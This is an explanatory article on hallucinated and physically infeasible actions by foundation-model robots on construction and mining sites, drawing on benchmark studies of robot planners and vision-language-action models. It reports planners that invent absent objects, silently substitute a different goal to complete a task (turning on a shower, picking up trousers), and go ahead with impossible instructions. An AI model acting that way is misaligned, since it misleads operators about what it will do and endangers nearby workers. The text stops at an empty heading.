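# Hallucinated and physically infeasible actions by foundation-model robots near people on construction and mining sites

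## What do foundation models do in construction and mining robots, and how can their actions be wrong?

Foundation models are large AI models, best known from the language models behind chatbots, that developers pretrain on broad data, much of it from the internet, and then use for many tasks. Researchers and robot makers have begun to use them in construction and mining machines to interpret camera images, turn instructions into plans and, in some designs, generate the movements themselves. Their flexibility is attractive because the work on a site changes from day to day. However, a model can produce plans that involve equipment that is not there, or commands for movements that the machine cannot make, and people often work within the machine's reach.

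In a made-up example, a delivery robot with a load limit of 500 kg works on a half-finished building. A supervisor types an order to take the 45 blocks at the gate up to the third floor. Each block weighs 20 kg, for a total of 900 kg. A sound plan has two trips, one with 25 blocks and one with 20, and uses the goods lift inside the building, because the crew took down the outside hoist on Friday. The robot's model might instead produce a plan that uses the hoist, which is factually wrong. It might have the robot unload on the third floor before loading anything at the gate, which is logically inconsistent. Or it might have the robot carry all 45 blocks at once, which is physically infeasible.

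*Foundation Models for Autonomous Robots in Unstructured Environments* (Naderi, Shojaei and Huang, 2024), a review of 147 studies, describes two ways of using robots on such sites without a foundation model. Engineers can program or train a machine for one narrow job, but then even a small variation may require manual adjustment. Or a person can steer the machine remotely, which adds human judgement but lets connection delays disrupt the work. A foundation model might avoid both problems by letting the delivery robot handle an order that nobody had programmed.

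### From instruction to movement

The robot's software receives the typed order along with camera images, distance measurements and perhaps a building information model (BIM), a digital record of the building's parts, their positions and their properties. Perception software uses the images and measurements to identify what is around the robot, such as a pallet of blocks six metres ahead and a doorway to the left with two people beside it. The planner, another part of the software, then chooses which actions to take and in what order, such as driving to the pallet, loading 25 blocks and driving to the lift. The controller turns each step into motor or hydraulic commands, and the robot moves. Naderi and colleagues draw a similar chain, with perception, reasoning and planning in a "cognitive module" and control, navigation and object handling in an "acting module".

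Foundation models can be used at several points in a robot's control system. A language model takes in text and produces text, including plans and robot code, so it fits naturally as the planner. It receives the order, a written description of the scene and a list of the actions available to the robot, and it outputs the steps. It has no access to the camera, so an error in the scene description carries over into the plan.

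A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. Given a photograph of the building's east face and a question about how to get blocks upstairs, it might return a complete plan or a description of the scene for another program to use. The term is also applied to models that don't produce text. One example is CLIP, the vision-language model used most in the robotics studies that Naderi and colleagues reviewed, which scores how well a caption fits an image.

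A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements, such as a small shift of the arm or a change in wheel speed, and repeats this many times as new images come in. It does the planner's work and much of the controller's, though ordinary motor control usually still drives the motors.

The model's place in the control system affects how easy its mistakes are to catch. A language-model planner produces a list of steps that a verifier (a program, model or person that accepts or rejects a proposed action or plan) can check before the robot moves. A site engineer could strike out a step such as "Use the east hoist." A VLA may produce nothing to read, so the first sign of a mistake can be the robot's movement. With either design, a machine that works near people also needs safety functions (protective functions, such as an emergency stop, designed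 to work regardless of the model's output).

Most of the research up to 2024 concerned planning and perception. In the 76 robotics studies that Naderi and colleagues examined, language models made up 69% of the foundation models in use and vision-language models another 20%. Perception, planning and other cognitive tasks accounted for 72% of the uses, and control, navigation and manipulation for the other 28%. Thirty-six of the studies included a test on a real robot, most often a single arm, which is very different from a loaded machine on a muddy ramp. They found only a few "robot transformers", models that go beyond text and images towards movement. Work on vision-language-action models (VLAs) has grown a great deal since then, so these shares don't show what a laboratory would build now.

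### What counts as a wrong action

The terms for the three errors in the block delivery come from Naderi and colleagues, who write that foundation models often "hallucinate", meaning that they produce outputs that are "factually incorrect, logically inconsistent, or physically infeasible". This definition covers two kinds of error that are useful to distinguish. A hallucinated action, such as the hoist or the premature unloading, rests on an invented object, state or fact, or contradicts the rest of the plan. An infeasible action, such as the 900 kg lift, is one that physics, the surroundings or the machine's limits rule out.

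An action can be both hallucinated and infeasible. The plan with the hoist is both, because a robot cannot ride a hoist that is no longer there. The overweight lift could have happened in two ways. The planner may have had the correct limit of 500 kg in its input and still produced a single load of 45 blocks, or it may have filled a gap in its input with an invented limit of 1,000 kg, which led to the infeasible action. The crew would see the same result either way, but an engineer would fix the two errors differently. Supplying the load limit would help only if the planner didn't already have it.

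Logical inconsistency is harder to spot than the block example suggests, because each step in an inconsistent plan can be sensible by itself. A robot can load at the gate and unload on the third floor, but it can't unload before it has loaded. Anyone would notice that mistake in a four-step plan. It is much easier to miss an error in a sixty-step plan for three machines, such as a step that assumes the lift is at the third floor when an earlier step has sent it to the ground.

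Infeasible actions can also be dangerous, because a robot can often begin an action it cannot complete. If the model commands a 900 kg lift that is beyond the machine's capacity, a well-designed controller may reject the command, and the mistake wastes a few minutes. A machine without that check may raise the load partway, strain its hydraulics or tip over. The outcome depends more on the rest of the machine than on the model.

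The hoist, the premature unloading and the overweight lift are all failures of grounding, which means tying a model's output to what is present and possible at the site. Robots also fail in other ways, three of which look similar to an observer.

A robot may carry out a bad instruction correctly. If the supervisor orders the blocks onto a floor slab that has not yet hardened, and the robot delivers them there, the mistake is the supervisor's. A better system might have questioned the order, but the robot invented nothing. A machine may also have a mechanical fault, such as a brake that fails on the ramp even though the plan and commands were right. Even an action that matches the site, is consistent and stays well within the machine's limits may be dangerous. For example, the robot might take 25 blocks to the real lift by the shortest clear route, which passes a hand's breadth behind a bricklayer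 who is about to step back. That plan would pass checks for invented objects and for the load limit. Preventing hallucinated and infeasible actions is therefore not enough to make a robot safe to stand next to.

Some errors are hard to classify. Suppose nobody updated the BIM after Friday, so it still shows the hoist, and the planner includes the hoist in its plan. The plan is as wrong as before, but the software read its data correctly and the error is in the record. Or suppose dust covers the lens and a vision-language model labels a grey smear as a hoist. The camera and the model both contributed to the error. After an accident, an investigator would often struggle to tell these causes apart unless the robot had saved its images, inputs and plan.

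### Why construction sites and mines are hard places for a model

Naderi and colleagues call such places unstructured environments, which lack clear organisation or parameters that an engineer could fix in advance. They rate five of them on three factors from a textbook on automated planning by Ghallab, Nau and Traverso. The first is how often and how much the environment changes. The second is observability, roughly the amount of lasting information that a robot can count on having. The third is uncertainty, the degree and impact of unpredictable events.

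| Environment | Observability | Uncertainty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction sites | Low | High | High |
| Mines | Low | High | High |
| Post-disaster zones | Very low | Very high | High |
| Urban environments | High | Medium | Very high |
| Housing | High | Medium | Medium |

The block delivery illustrates the first row. The site changed when the crew took down a hoist on Friday. Observability is low because the robot at the gate cannot see the east face, and the walls it might use as landmarks did not exist last month. Uncertainty includes events such as a lorry arriving early and blocking the ramp. Any of these can make a plan that was correct at seven in the morning wrong by ten.

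By the table's rating, a city street changes more than a construction site, yet a robot on a street has far more stable information to rely on, presumably because kerbs, lane markings and maps stay the same. On a construction site, the work itself keeps changing the landmarks. Success with self-driving cars is therefore encouraging for construction machines, but it is limited evidence of how well they will work.

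The reviewers assigned these ratings by "rule of thumb", without measuring anything, and allow that unusual cases will differ. A single row for mining also covers both a wide haul road in an open pit, which trucks may use for months, and an underground heading that advances with every blast. The ordering is believable, but readers can't infer error rates from it.

In the same review, Naderi and colleagues give hallucination one paragraph in a long discussion of future challenges. They write that it typically arises when a model lacks a valid response to a situation, and that changeable surroundings make it worse. They say it matters most when a robot has to do many kinds of task, especially tasks that rarely appeared in its training data. The technical term for situations that the training data represent poorly is "out of distribution". Naderi and colleagues call such inaccuracies unacceptable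 in settings with people around.

They name two remedies. The first is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which looks up relevant documents or data and gives them to the model before it answers. For the delivery robot, this could be Friday's record of the hoist's removal. The second is to have the robot ask for help. The reviewers cite KnowNo, a method by Ren and colleagues that measures a language model's uncertainty about a robot task and prompts the system to request help when it is high. Abstention is the broader term for declining to act or asking a person instead of producing a plan.

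The paragraph is a diagnosis based on wide reading in the field. It contains no experiment, count of hallucinations or comparison of the remedies, and the literature behind it could hardly have supplied them for a working site. Of the 147 studies, 71 dealt with foundation models in unstructured environments, over 37% of them in architecture, engineering and construction. They covered topics such as safety training, hazard recognition, contract review and scheduling. None of the 71 validated its application with a robot working in such an environment.

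Most foundation models in 2024 ran in data centres, so robots had to reach them over a network. Naderi and colleagues count the resulting delay as a barrier in mines and on construction sites, where a robot may need to react at once. The delay can also make an action wrong. If a worker walks into a doorway after the robot's camera has taken its picture, a plan that was accurate for the picture sends the robot towards the worker.

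### What is in use in late 2026

Naderi and colleagues graded robots from level 0 (manual control) to level 5 (full automation). They placed 2024 research close to level 3, at which a robot manages tasks in specific environments with some human intervention. Their example of a level 0 machine was an excavator, but two years later, excavators are digging on American construction sites with nobody in the cab.

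Bedrock Robotics (2026), a San Francisco company whose founders came from the self-driving car firm Waymo, announced on 17 August that its machines were working fully autonomously for customers. It named three projects: a water treatment plant in Nevada with Sundt Construction, a large earthwork site in Texas with Champion Site Prep, and a civil works project of 1.2 million cubic yards with Zachry Construction. The machines have done paid work since then, according to Dina (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation for robot diggers*. They do early, rough jobs, which Bedrock's chief technology officer, Kevin Peterson, described to Oitzman (2026), in *Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off*, as clearing earth, preparing for foundations, and cut and fill (digging soil from high ground and placing it on low ground).

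Bedrock Robotics describes an "end-to-end" machine learning model, trained across tens of thousands of hours in the field, in which one learned system turns sensor data into movement. A site manager sets the initial plan for what to dig. The model then perceives the surroundings, plans the excavator's motion, including how the arm and bucket move, and carries out the digging.

Nothing Bedrock has published on these machines shows that they use a language model. The company lists language models among its staff's areas of expertise, but that doesn't establish what the machines run. In an interview with Oitzman (2025), in *Bedrock Robotics announces autonomous excavation milestone*, chief executive Boris Sofman compared the system's output with a language model's. He said that a language model puts out words, while Bedrock's system is "spitting out a trajectory for a high-dimensional machine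 and body", and added that the system learns to emulate the best operators. Bedrock also hasn't said whether its model started from a broadly pretrained one, so even the term "foundation model" may not fit, and calling it a "VLA" would be a guess.

The likely errors depend on the controller's architecture. A controller with no language model will not write a plan that calls for a hoist that isn't there. It could still misread a scene or generate a movement that is wrong for the soil in front of it because it trained on different soil. An excavator making such a mistake is far heavier than a delivery robot. By late 2025, Bedrock had fitted its system to machines weighing 20 to 80 tons.

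Outsiders have little evidence about safety beyond the company's own statements. Bedrock Robotics says that the excavators work alongside other equipment without barriers, that a machine stops when a person or unauthorised object comes too close and stays still until the area is clear, and that it ran a year of supervised testing on active sites before the change. Peterson told Oitzman that a machine monitors its own progress and calls for help if it gets stuck. These claims may well be true, but the company's announcement gives no stopping distances, counts of missed or false detections, or record of interventions. It also leaves unclear whether the automatic stop depends on the same learned model that moves the arm. If it does, misreading the scene once could make the machine both move wrongly and fail to stop. Even the simpler claims need some care. The release describes a same-day installation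 on a contractor's existing machines, but Oitzman reported nine days later that Bedrock was so far deploying only new equipment, which it had fitted out and tested at its headquarters.

FieldAI, a Californian company, calls its products Field Foundation Models. Its undated product page, *Field Foundation Models™*, describes separate layers of models: one for balance, walking and handling objects, one for longer missions, and one that divides work among several robots. Everything runs on the robot, with no connection to a data centre, which would remove the network delay that worried the 2024 reviewers. The models are apparently not language models fitted to robots. FieldAI's chief executive, Ali Agha, told Oitzman (2025) that the company had declined to "shoehorn" large language and vision models into robots and deal with their hallucinations afterwards (*FieldAI raises $405M to scale 'physics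 first' foundation models for robots*).

FieldAI's robots mostly walk, look and measure. McLaren Construction, a British contractor, will start with four-legged robots that take 360-degree photographs and produce point clouds (sets of measured 3D points). According to The Construction Index, the robots will also make safety patrols, and software will compare their scans with the design model to find work built in the wrong place. McLaren expects the range of tasks to grow, but the initial tasks don't include lifting or digging. In the United States, Big-D Construction has tested FieldAI's systems for more than two years and is now moving from pilots to wider use, Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported in April. In Japan, the contractor Kajima has used four-legged robots commercially since 2025 to photograph and measure its sites, according to *Nhật Bản triển khai robot AI vật lý vào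 thực tế*, a report by Vietnam's national broadcaster, VOV.

The customers' accounts support only the claim that the models steer these fairly small robots over stairs and through doors and clutter while the robots collect data. A wrong action here means a bad step or a blocked passage, which could hurt someone on a staircase. A false entry in a safety patrol's report could also cause harm if a crew trusted it and walked towards an edge with no guardrail.

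The larger claim comes only from FieldAI, which states that its system "stops hallucinations before they become actions" because the robot slows down, takes another route or gathers more information when the model is uncertain about an obstacle. This is a sensible design, a form of abstention built into the planner, but FieldAI offers no test results with it. The method also has an obvious weak point. The robot slows down for an obstacle only if the software detects uncertainty, so it may not slow down when the model is confident and wrong. The company's figure of "hundreds of sites" in *Field-Deployed General Robot Intelligence* shows how widely customers use the robots, but not how often the robots err.

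Caterpillar, the largest maker of construction and mining equipment, announced its collaboration with FieldAI on 2 September (Caterpillar, 2026). Two days later, *Caterpillar partners with FieldAI for equipment automation* (Thibault, 2026) presented it as a step towards automating Caterpillar's own range of machines. The collaboration may lead there, but its early applications do not yet support that headline. *Caterpillar and FieldAI Advance AI-Powered Jobsite Tech* (Calloway, 2026) lists autonomous inspections, digital twins (virtual models of a site that operational data keep current), earlier warning of risks, and optimisation through simulation, none of which involves a FieldAI model operating a bulldozer. Calloway adds that the companies described early-stage uses and disclosed no specific sites.

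Other contractors are still at the trial stage. DECN's *Shimizu Corp. to Full-Scale Implementation of Physical AI* (2026) reported in July that Shimizu, another large Japanese builder, was testing humanoid robots on camera patrols and robot arms that learned to paint by imitating people. The painting arms are worth watching because they use learned movements to do physical work at close quarters.

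It is less clear whether foundation models control machines in mines. Driverless haul trucks have worked in large open-pit mines since about 2008. They follow mapped routes by satellite positioning while a central system assigns their trips. This design is roughly a decade older than the first foundation models and does not need one. FieldAI lists mining among its industries, and the venture arm of the mining company BHP is one of its investors, but neither fact shows that a model controls a mining machine. Calloway, writing for a mining publication, notes that the Caterpillar announcement is not about a mining deployment and does not single out the division that serves mining customers. Canadian Mining Journal's *Caterpillar, FieldAI collab on industrial automation* mentions inspections and data analysis as possible early uses, but not haulage. Bedrock's three announced projects are all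 construction work.

Mines probably still rely on conventional autonomy to move ore and use foundation models, if at all, to help with inspection and interpretation. This is an inference from what a handful of companies have and have not announced. A mine could be testing a language-model planner for its loaders without disclosing it, so a survey of operators would provide better evidence than press releases.

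## Why do language-model planners invent objects and steps?

*A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (Hunt, Ramchurn and Soorati, 2024) explains that the written scene given to a language-model planner can be as simple as a list of named objects to choose from. For the block delivery, that list might contain the blocks, gate, ramp, goods lift and third floor.

The model then writes the plan one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, using the order, the scene list and whatever it has already written. A function called softmax turns each score $z_i$ into a probability:

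$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the plan so far reads "Drive to the", and the only serious candidates for the next word are "hoist" with a score of 3 and "lift" with a score of 2. The hoist then gets a probability of 73% and the lift 27%. The hoist isn't on the scene list, which should lower its score. But text about raising blocks up half-finished buildings often mentions hoists, which raises the score, and nothing in the formula sets the probability of an absent object to zero. *3D-VCD* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about 3D scenes, describes how these models give high probabilities to objects that suit the text but are missing from the surroundings. It identifies the cause by distorting the scene data. If the model still names the same object, the scene probably had little to do with the answer.

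An invented object tends to lead to invented steps. Once "hoist" is in the plan, the model computes the next token partly from that word, and the most likely continuation is to load the hoist, send it up and unload it. *VagueBench* (2026), a benchmark for robot planners, writes the plan at step $t$ as $z_t = f(I, o_t, h_t)$, where $I$ is the instruction, $o_t$ the latest observation and $h_t$ the history. A new observation can expose the mistake when the robot reaches the east face and finds no hoist. A planner that writes all its steps in advance gets no such correction until the robot is already moving.

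### How HEAL defines and provokes invention

The most direct evidence comes from *HEAL* (Chakraborty, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), which tested what planners do when an instruction doesn't match the scene. The planner receives a task description and a list of objects with their current and possible states. It outputs goals in linear temporal logic, a formal notation. Some goals specify an object's state (the washing machine is on), and others relate two objects (the soap is inside the washing machine). Other software would then turn these goals into actions, so a mistake in the goals would carry through to the robot's movements.

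For an input $x$ and an output $y$, they define hallucination as

$$H(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y \text{ mentions an object } o \notin \mathcal{O} \text{ or a state } s \notin \mathcal{S}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of objects in the scene and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of allowed states. An example of an invented state is "arranged" for a chair whose only possible states were clean, free, grabbed and occupied.

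In practice the test compares the output with the scene list, so if an outdated BIM puts the dismantled hoist on the list, a plan that uses the hoist scores 0 for hallucination. The definition is also narrower than "hallucinated action" as used here. A plan that unloads the blocks before loading them scores 0 because it mentions only real objects.

Chakraborty and colleagues made 2,574 probes by altering household tasks from two simulators, VirtualHome and BEHAVIOR. In 438 probes, they added a mention of an absent object to the instruction, such as a warning not to bump into a printer. In 1,260, they removed an object needed for the task from the scene's object list. In 438, they replaced the names of scene objects with synonyms, such as "pail" for "bucket". In the other 438, they swapped the scene for an unrelated one, so that a laundry task might come with a table and a plate. The planner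 should return no plan when a needed object is missing or the scene is wrong, but the original task still makes sense when the instruction mentions an extra object or the scene uses synonyms.

One study scored 12 models with two measures borrowed from image captioning. CHAIR is the share of mentioned objects that are invented. For POPE, the output is checked for objects known to be absent, and the score is the share of checks that find one. If a plan mentions ten objects and only one, a hoist, is invented, CHAIR is 10%, but a POPE check for the hoist finds it.

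The CHAIR results for objects in VirtualHome, in per cent, include these:

| Model | Unaltered task | Distractor added | Needed object removed | Synonyms | Unrelated scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.0 | 2.9 | 7.6 | 22.6 | 36.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 0.6 | 22.4 | 5.7 | 36.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.1 | 2.2 | 16.6 | 31.0 | 14.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
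| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 25.6 | 20.4 | 17.0 | 38.5 |

The last column holds the headline result, but it is an extreme case, since few supervisors will order a block delivery on a site with no blocks, gate or lift. One missing hoist is closer to the removal probes, where GPT-4o's CHAIR figure of 7.6% looks low. It is low partly because the plans also mention many real objects. The same probes look worse under POPE, where the removed object appeared in 31.1% of checks for GPT-4o, 45.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

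Rates were mostly lower in BEHAVIOR, where the removed object appeared in 10.7% of checks for GPT-4o and 3.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the tasks. BEHAVIOR's descriptions spell out simple placements, such as putting a modem under a table, while a VirtualHome task such as writing an email leaves the model to supply the steps. An instruction like "Take the 45 blocks up to the third floor" is closer to the email task, so the VirtualHome results are probably more relevant to construction, though neither simulator's results establish a rate for a real site.

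Some of the counted errors are also harmless. A model given the printer warning produced a goal of not touching the printer, which counts as an invention but would hurt nobody. The synonym errors are mostly differences in naming, such as writing "bucket" where the list had "pail". A person would know what to fetch, but software that looks objects up by name might stop.

### Why the missing object comes back

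When researchers removed both the washing machine and the soap from a laundry scene, models tended to restore the machine but not the soap. They attribute this to co-occurrence bias, the tendency to add things that usually appear together in the training data. On a construction site, the same bias could lead a planner to assume that a slab edge has a guardrail because descriptions of slab edges often include one.

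The explanation is plausible, but the laundry example is weak support for it. Soap also goes with laundry, but the washing machine is more important to the task. Chakraborty and colleagues observe that models restore core objects more readily than peripheral ones. HEAL has no probes that vary how often objects appear together while keeping their importance the same, which would be needed to separate the two causes.

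The text that some models write before answering can help explain why they invent objects. Given a laundry task and a scene containing only a table, a cupboard and a plate, a small Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs first wrote that the washing machine was not on the list. It then included the machine anyway, "because the task involves loading clothes into it". Such text is an imperfect guide to what a model computes, but it suggests that the model probably didn't overlook the machine's absence and that the task overrode the list.

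More reasoning may make hallucination worse. Given an unrelated scene in VirtualHome, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a CHAIR rate of 36.0% with its "thinking" mode on and 18.4% with it off. With synonyms, however, turning the mode on lowered the rate from 12.7% to 5.7%. Extra reasoning seems to help a model match names, but also to lead it to conclude that an absent object is present.

### Completing the task instead of refusing it

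A planner can invent no objects and still do something dangerous. In one HEAL probe, the task was to turn on a washing machine, but the model set a goal of turning on a shower. The scene contained a shower and "on" was an allowed state, so the output passed the hallucination test. In another probe, the output included a statement that there was no cat to pick up, but the goal it gave was to pick up a pair of trousers. A site planner that replaced a missing hoist with a nearby excavator would pass the same test, even if a bricklayer were standing under the bucket.

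Among the VirtualHome outputs that contained nothing invented, Chakraborty and colleagues counted how often five of the larger models refused or returned an empty plan, which ideally would have been 100% of the time. With an unrelated scene, Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 73.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 66.4%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43.3%, Llama 3.3 70B 19.0% and Mistral Large 17.3%. When only one needed object was missing, the rates ranged from 2.7% to 20.0%. Models therefore seem more likely to produce a substitute plan when the scene almost fits the task, as on a site with one dismantled hoist, than when it is plainly wrong.

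Even on unaltered tasks, outputs with no invented content were often poor. The same five models had F1 scores between 26 and 43 out of 100. F1 combines the share of a model's goals that were correct with the share of the correct goals that it produced.

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried sending the planner a correction and asking for a second answer. They either said only that its response was inconsistent with the scene or named the absent objects. They tested both corrections on three small open models in VirtualHome. With distractors, CHAIR fell from 25.6–27.1% to 9.0–12.1% after the general correction and to 2.0–4.4% after the specific one.

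The unrelated scenes were harder to fix:

| Model | CHAIR: no feedback | General | Specific | POPE: no feedback | General | Specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 38.5 | 19.4 | 17.2 | 66.5 | 59.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.6 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 66.8 | 60.6 | 34.7 |
| Qwen 14B | 50.6 | 18.9 | 20.8 | 70.7 | 55.4 | 42.4 |

After the specific message, absent objects still appeared in a quarter to two-fifths of the checks, even though the message had listed them as missing. The researchers measured only whether inventions remained, so a model that dropped the washing machine and turned on the shower would have counted as a success.

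HEAL evaluates only symbolic goals, which no robot carried out, so it can't show how many errors a controller would have blocked or how many would have caused harm. Its scenes are homes, with no hoists, loads, mud or crews. It also leaves out errors about counts, attributes and positions, all of which matter when a robot has to put 25 blocks in a particular place. The cause of the errors is probably the same on construction and mining sites, where a planner would also fill gaps between its instructions and the scene. The percentages are specific to the simulators and to models from 2025 or earlier.

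### What newer planners do

*The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) tested later models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should decline, using 1,250 still images from robotics datasets, mostly of indoor scenes. Of these instructions, 1,250 required something that was absent from the image. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash declined the most of these, 75.2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 declined 59.4%, Google's robotics model Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 31.7%, and GPT-5.4 declined 10.4%. Newer models and models made for robots are evidently not always better at declining such instructions.

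GPT-5.4 was no better at declining impossible actions than at declining instructions that involved missing objects. It declined one of 50 instructions that broke a physical limit, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. When several objects fitted the description, it declined none of 420. When it went ahead, it most often chose arbitrarily between possible targets (964 cases), and in 430 cases it made the target up. More reasoning again made performance worse. When an object was missing, GPT-5.4 Mini declined 12.7% of instructions with no reasoning and 4.6% at the highest reasoning setting.

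Yeke and colleagues' default prompt asked the model to respond as a robot attempting the task and never mentioned refusal. When they added a policy on when to abstain, with examples, Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 declined 93.6% of a 1,000-instruction sample, up from 18.2%, and GPT-5.4 Mini declined 88.6%, up from 15.4%. Much of the failure to refuse therefore came from the prompt, which engineers can change. It is less clear how useful the change would be on a site, because every instruction in the sample deserved a refusal. A planner that declined everything would be useless to a crew but would have scored 100%.

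The type of problem also matters. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) found that models handled conflicts stated in their instructions far better than missing information, which they often made up. A planner is therefore more likely to refuse an order to move the blocks without touching them than an order that requires a hoist missing from its scene list. In one sign of progress, *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was comparatively good at stopping when it lacked the means to finish a task. The paper tested software agents using digital tools, though, not robots.

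When the task is possible, invented objects are now a minor problem, and most mistakes concern the steps. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested six models on planning 100 cooking tasks and ran the plans in a simulated kitchen that tracked the state of every object. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, produced 17 error-free plans, GPT-5.4 produced 13 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced 11. Only a small share of the errors that blocked a step involved objects or actions that did not exist. More often, the plan required the robot to hold more than one thing at a time, which it could not do, or was inconsistent with the results of earlier steps, for instance by having the robot pour from a container that was already empty.

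Newer models may still invent things. The kitchen tasks were all feasible, and HEAL's larger models also rarely invented objects on feasible tasks. The two studies are compatible because models invent objects when one they need is missing and lose track of states when a plan is long.

Lu and colleagues emphasize latent failures, in which every step succeeds but harm comes later. For example, a robot might cut raw chicken and then cut salad on the same board. Between 29% and 56% of plans contained at least one such failure. On a building site, a robot could open a safety gate at the edge of the third floor, unload its blocks and drive away without closing the gate. Every step would succeed, but the open gate would endanger the next person to back towards the edge.

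They also asked the models to predict the effect of each action before committing to it, check for hazards and revise the step if necessary. GPT-5.4's share of error-free plans rose from 13% to 54%, Claude Opus 4.6's from 11% to 52%, and Gemini 3 Flash's only from 17% to 24%. Feedback from the simulator reduced blocked steps but not latent failures. When GPT-5.4 used ReAct, a method that showed it the result of each step before it chose the next, blocked steps fell from 1.75 per plan to 0.06, but latent failures rose from 1.11 to 1.98. A latent failure, such as an open gate, doesn't make the step fail, so a robot that learns only from failed steps gets no warning of it.

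### Errors that begin in the image

The HEAL planners received a correct written list of what was in the scene. A vision-language model works from images, which adds another source of hallucination. *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap* (2026) summarises earlier work that traces such errors to four sources: biased or irrelevant training data, an image encoder with limited resolution, a connecting module that can pass on only limited information, and a language model that gives too little weight to the information it receives. If a distant worker occupies only a few pixels and the encoder loses them, better instructions to the language model won't recover that information.

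Chakraborty and colleagues ran a small test with three open models and distractor instructions. The absent object appeared in 32% to 47% of checks when the models had only an image, 30% to 41% when they had only a text description, and 24% to 36% when they had both. These results modestly support giving a construction robot site records as well as the camera feed.

The leading models of 2026 see much better, but unevenly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt. The same five averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated attempts and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning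 helped far less with perception than with text. The researchers built the set from questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so these are not error rates for ordinary pictures. The drop under repetition is still relevant to a robot that has to interpret similar views all day.

Scores are far lower when a model must infer something that the image doesn't directly show. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on 522 such tasks, including whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars. People scored 93.1%, GPT-6 Astra 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 44.6%. They traced 53% of the 8,573 failures across all the models to misperceiving what was visible, 41% to wrong inferences about things the image didn't show, and only 5% to faulty logic. Mistakes about size and fit caused most of the failures on questions about whether an action was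 possible or a place was within reach. A planner must answer these questions before it sends a loaded robot through a doorway.

Without the images, GPT-6 Astra passed the same questions only 6.6% of the time, mostly on questions with two possible answers, where it picked one and made up details to support it. The benchmark's pictures and videos show everyday scenes. A site robot usually also has distance sensors that can measure a doorway directly, so the errors about size may shrink in practice. Those sensors help less with the 41%, such as working out that a pair of boots beside a pallet means someone is crouching behind it.

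## Why do models that generate movement produce impossible motions?

Many VLAs produce movement by starting from random numbers and reshaping them. This procedure can create impossible movements, such as pushing the robot's arm through a wall, even when the model has every fact about the site right.

*Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes two common designs. An autoregressive VLA such as OpenVLA outputs one token for each dimension of an action, much as a language model generates a sentence. A diffusion-based VLA such as π0 starts from random noise and refines all the dimensions together.

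Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, explain the noise-based procedure for π0.5, a later VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. The model outputs an action chunk, a short series of commands. In their experiments a chunk held 50 commands at intervals of 20 milliseconds, or one second of movement. The software first fills the chunk with random numbers from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. A neural network then takes in the images, the instruction and the noisy chunk, and outputs a direction in which to change the numbers. The software moves them a little way in that direction and repeats:

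$$A^{\tau+\frac{1}{n}} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{n}\,v(A^{\tau}, o, \tau)$$

Here $A^{\tau}$ is the chunk at stage $\tau$, which runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished movement). The model's input is $o$, the network's output is $v$, and $n$ is the number of steps, which was 5 for π0.5. The same input and noise always give the same chunk, but the same input with different noise can give a different movement.

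The network learns its directions from demonstrations. Wei, Wu and Haghbayan (2026) write in *Can Explicit Physical Feasibility Benefit VLA Learning?* that the usual training objective measures only how closely the output matches the demonstrated movement, and doesn't account for clearance, contact or collision. *PhysReflect-VLA* (2026) notes that most VLAs generate movements from learned correlations and don't check at run time whether they are physically feasible, so small errors can build up, especially in tasks that involve contact.

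### What the theory counts as invalid

Soh and Lim (2026) argue in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* that the noise-based design itself causes some impossible movements. They define physical validity with a function $f_{\text{phys}}(s,a)$, which equals 1 if carrying out action $a$ from physical state $s$ respects the physical and environmental constraints, and 0 otherwise. A chunk scores 1 only if every state along the way passes, so a chunk that moves a bucket through a wall to the right place scores 0.

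An action hallucination is an action that scores 0. For a model $\pi$ that turns noise $Z$ into an action, its probability in state $s$ is

$$H(s) = \Pr\left[f_{\text{phys}}(s, \pi(s,Z)) = 0\right]$$

The 900 kg lift is an action hallucination in this sense, even if the planner had the correct load limit. A plan hallucination is a series of actions that includes an invalid one or fails to reach the goal. A robot that safely delivers the blocks to the second floor instead of the third has produced a plan hallucination but no action hallucination.

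Soh and Lim's main results assume that the model knows the true state of the world, which rules out errors caused by a dusty lens or by records that still list a dismantled hoist. Any invalid movement their theory predicts therefore comes from the generator alone. Real models also make perception errors. Wu and colleagues traced wrong movements in three VLAs to misleading cues in the image background.

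### Two safe ways round an obstacle

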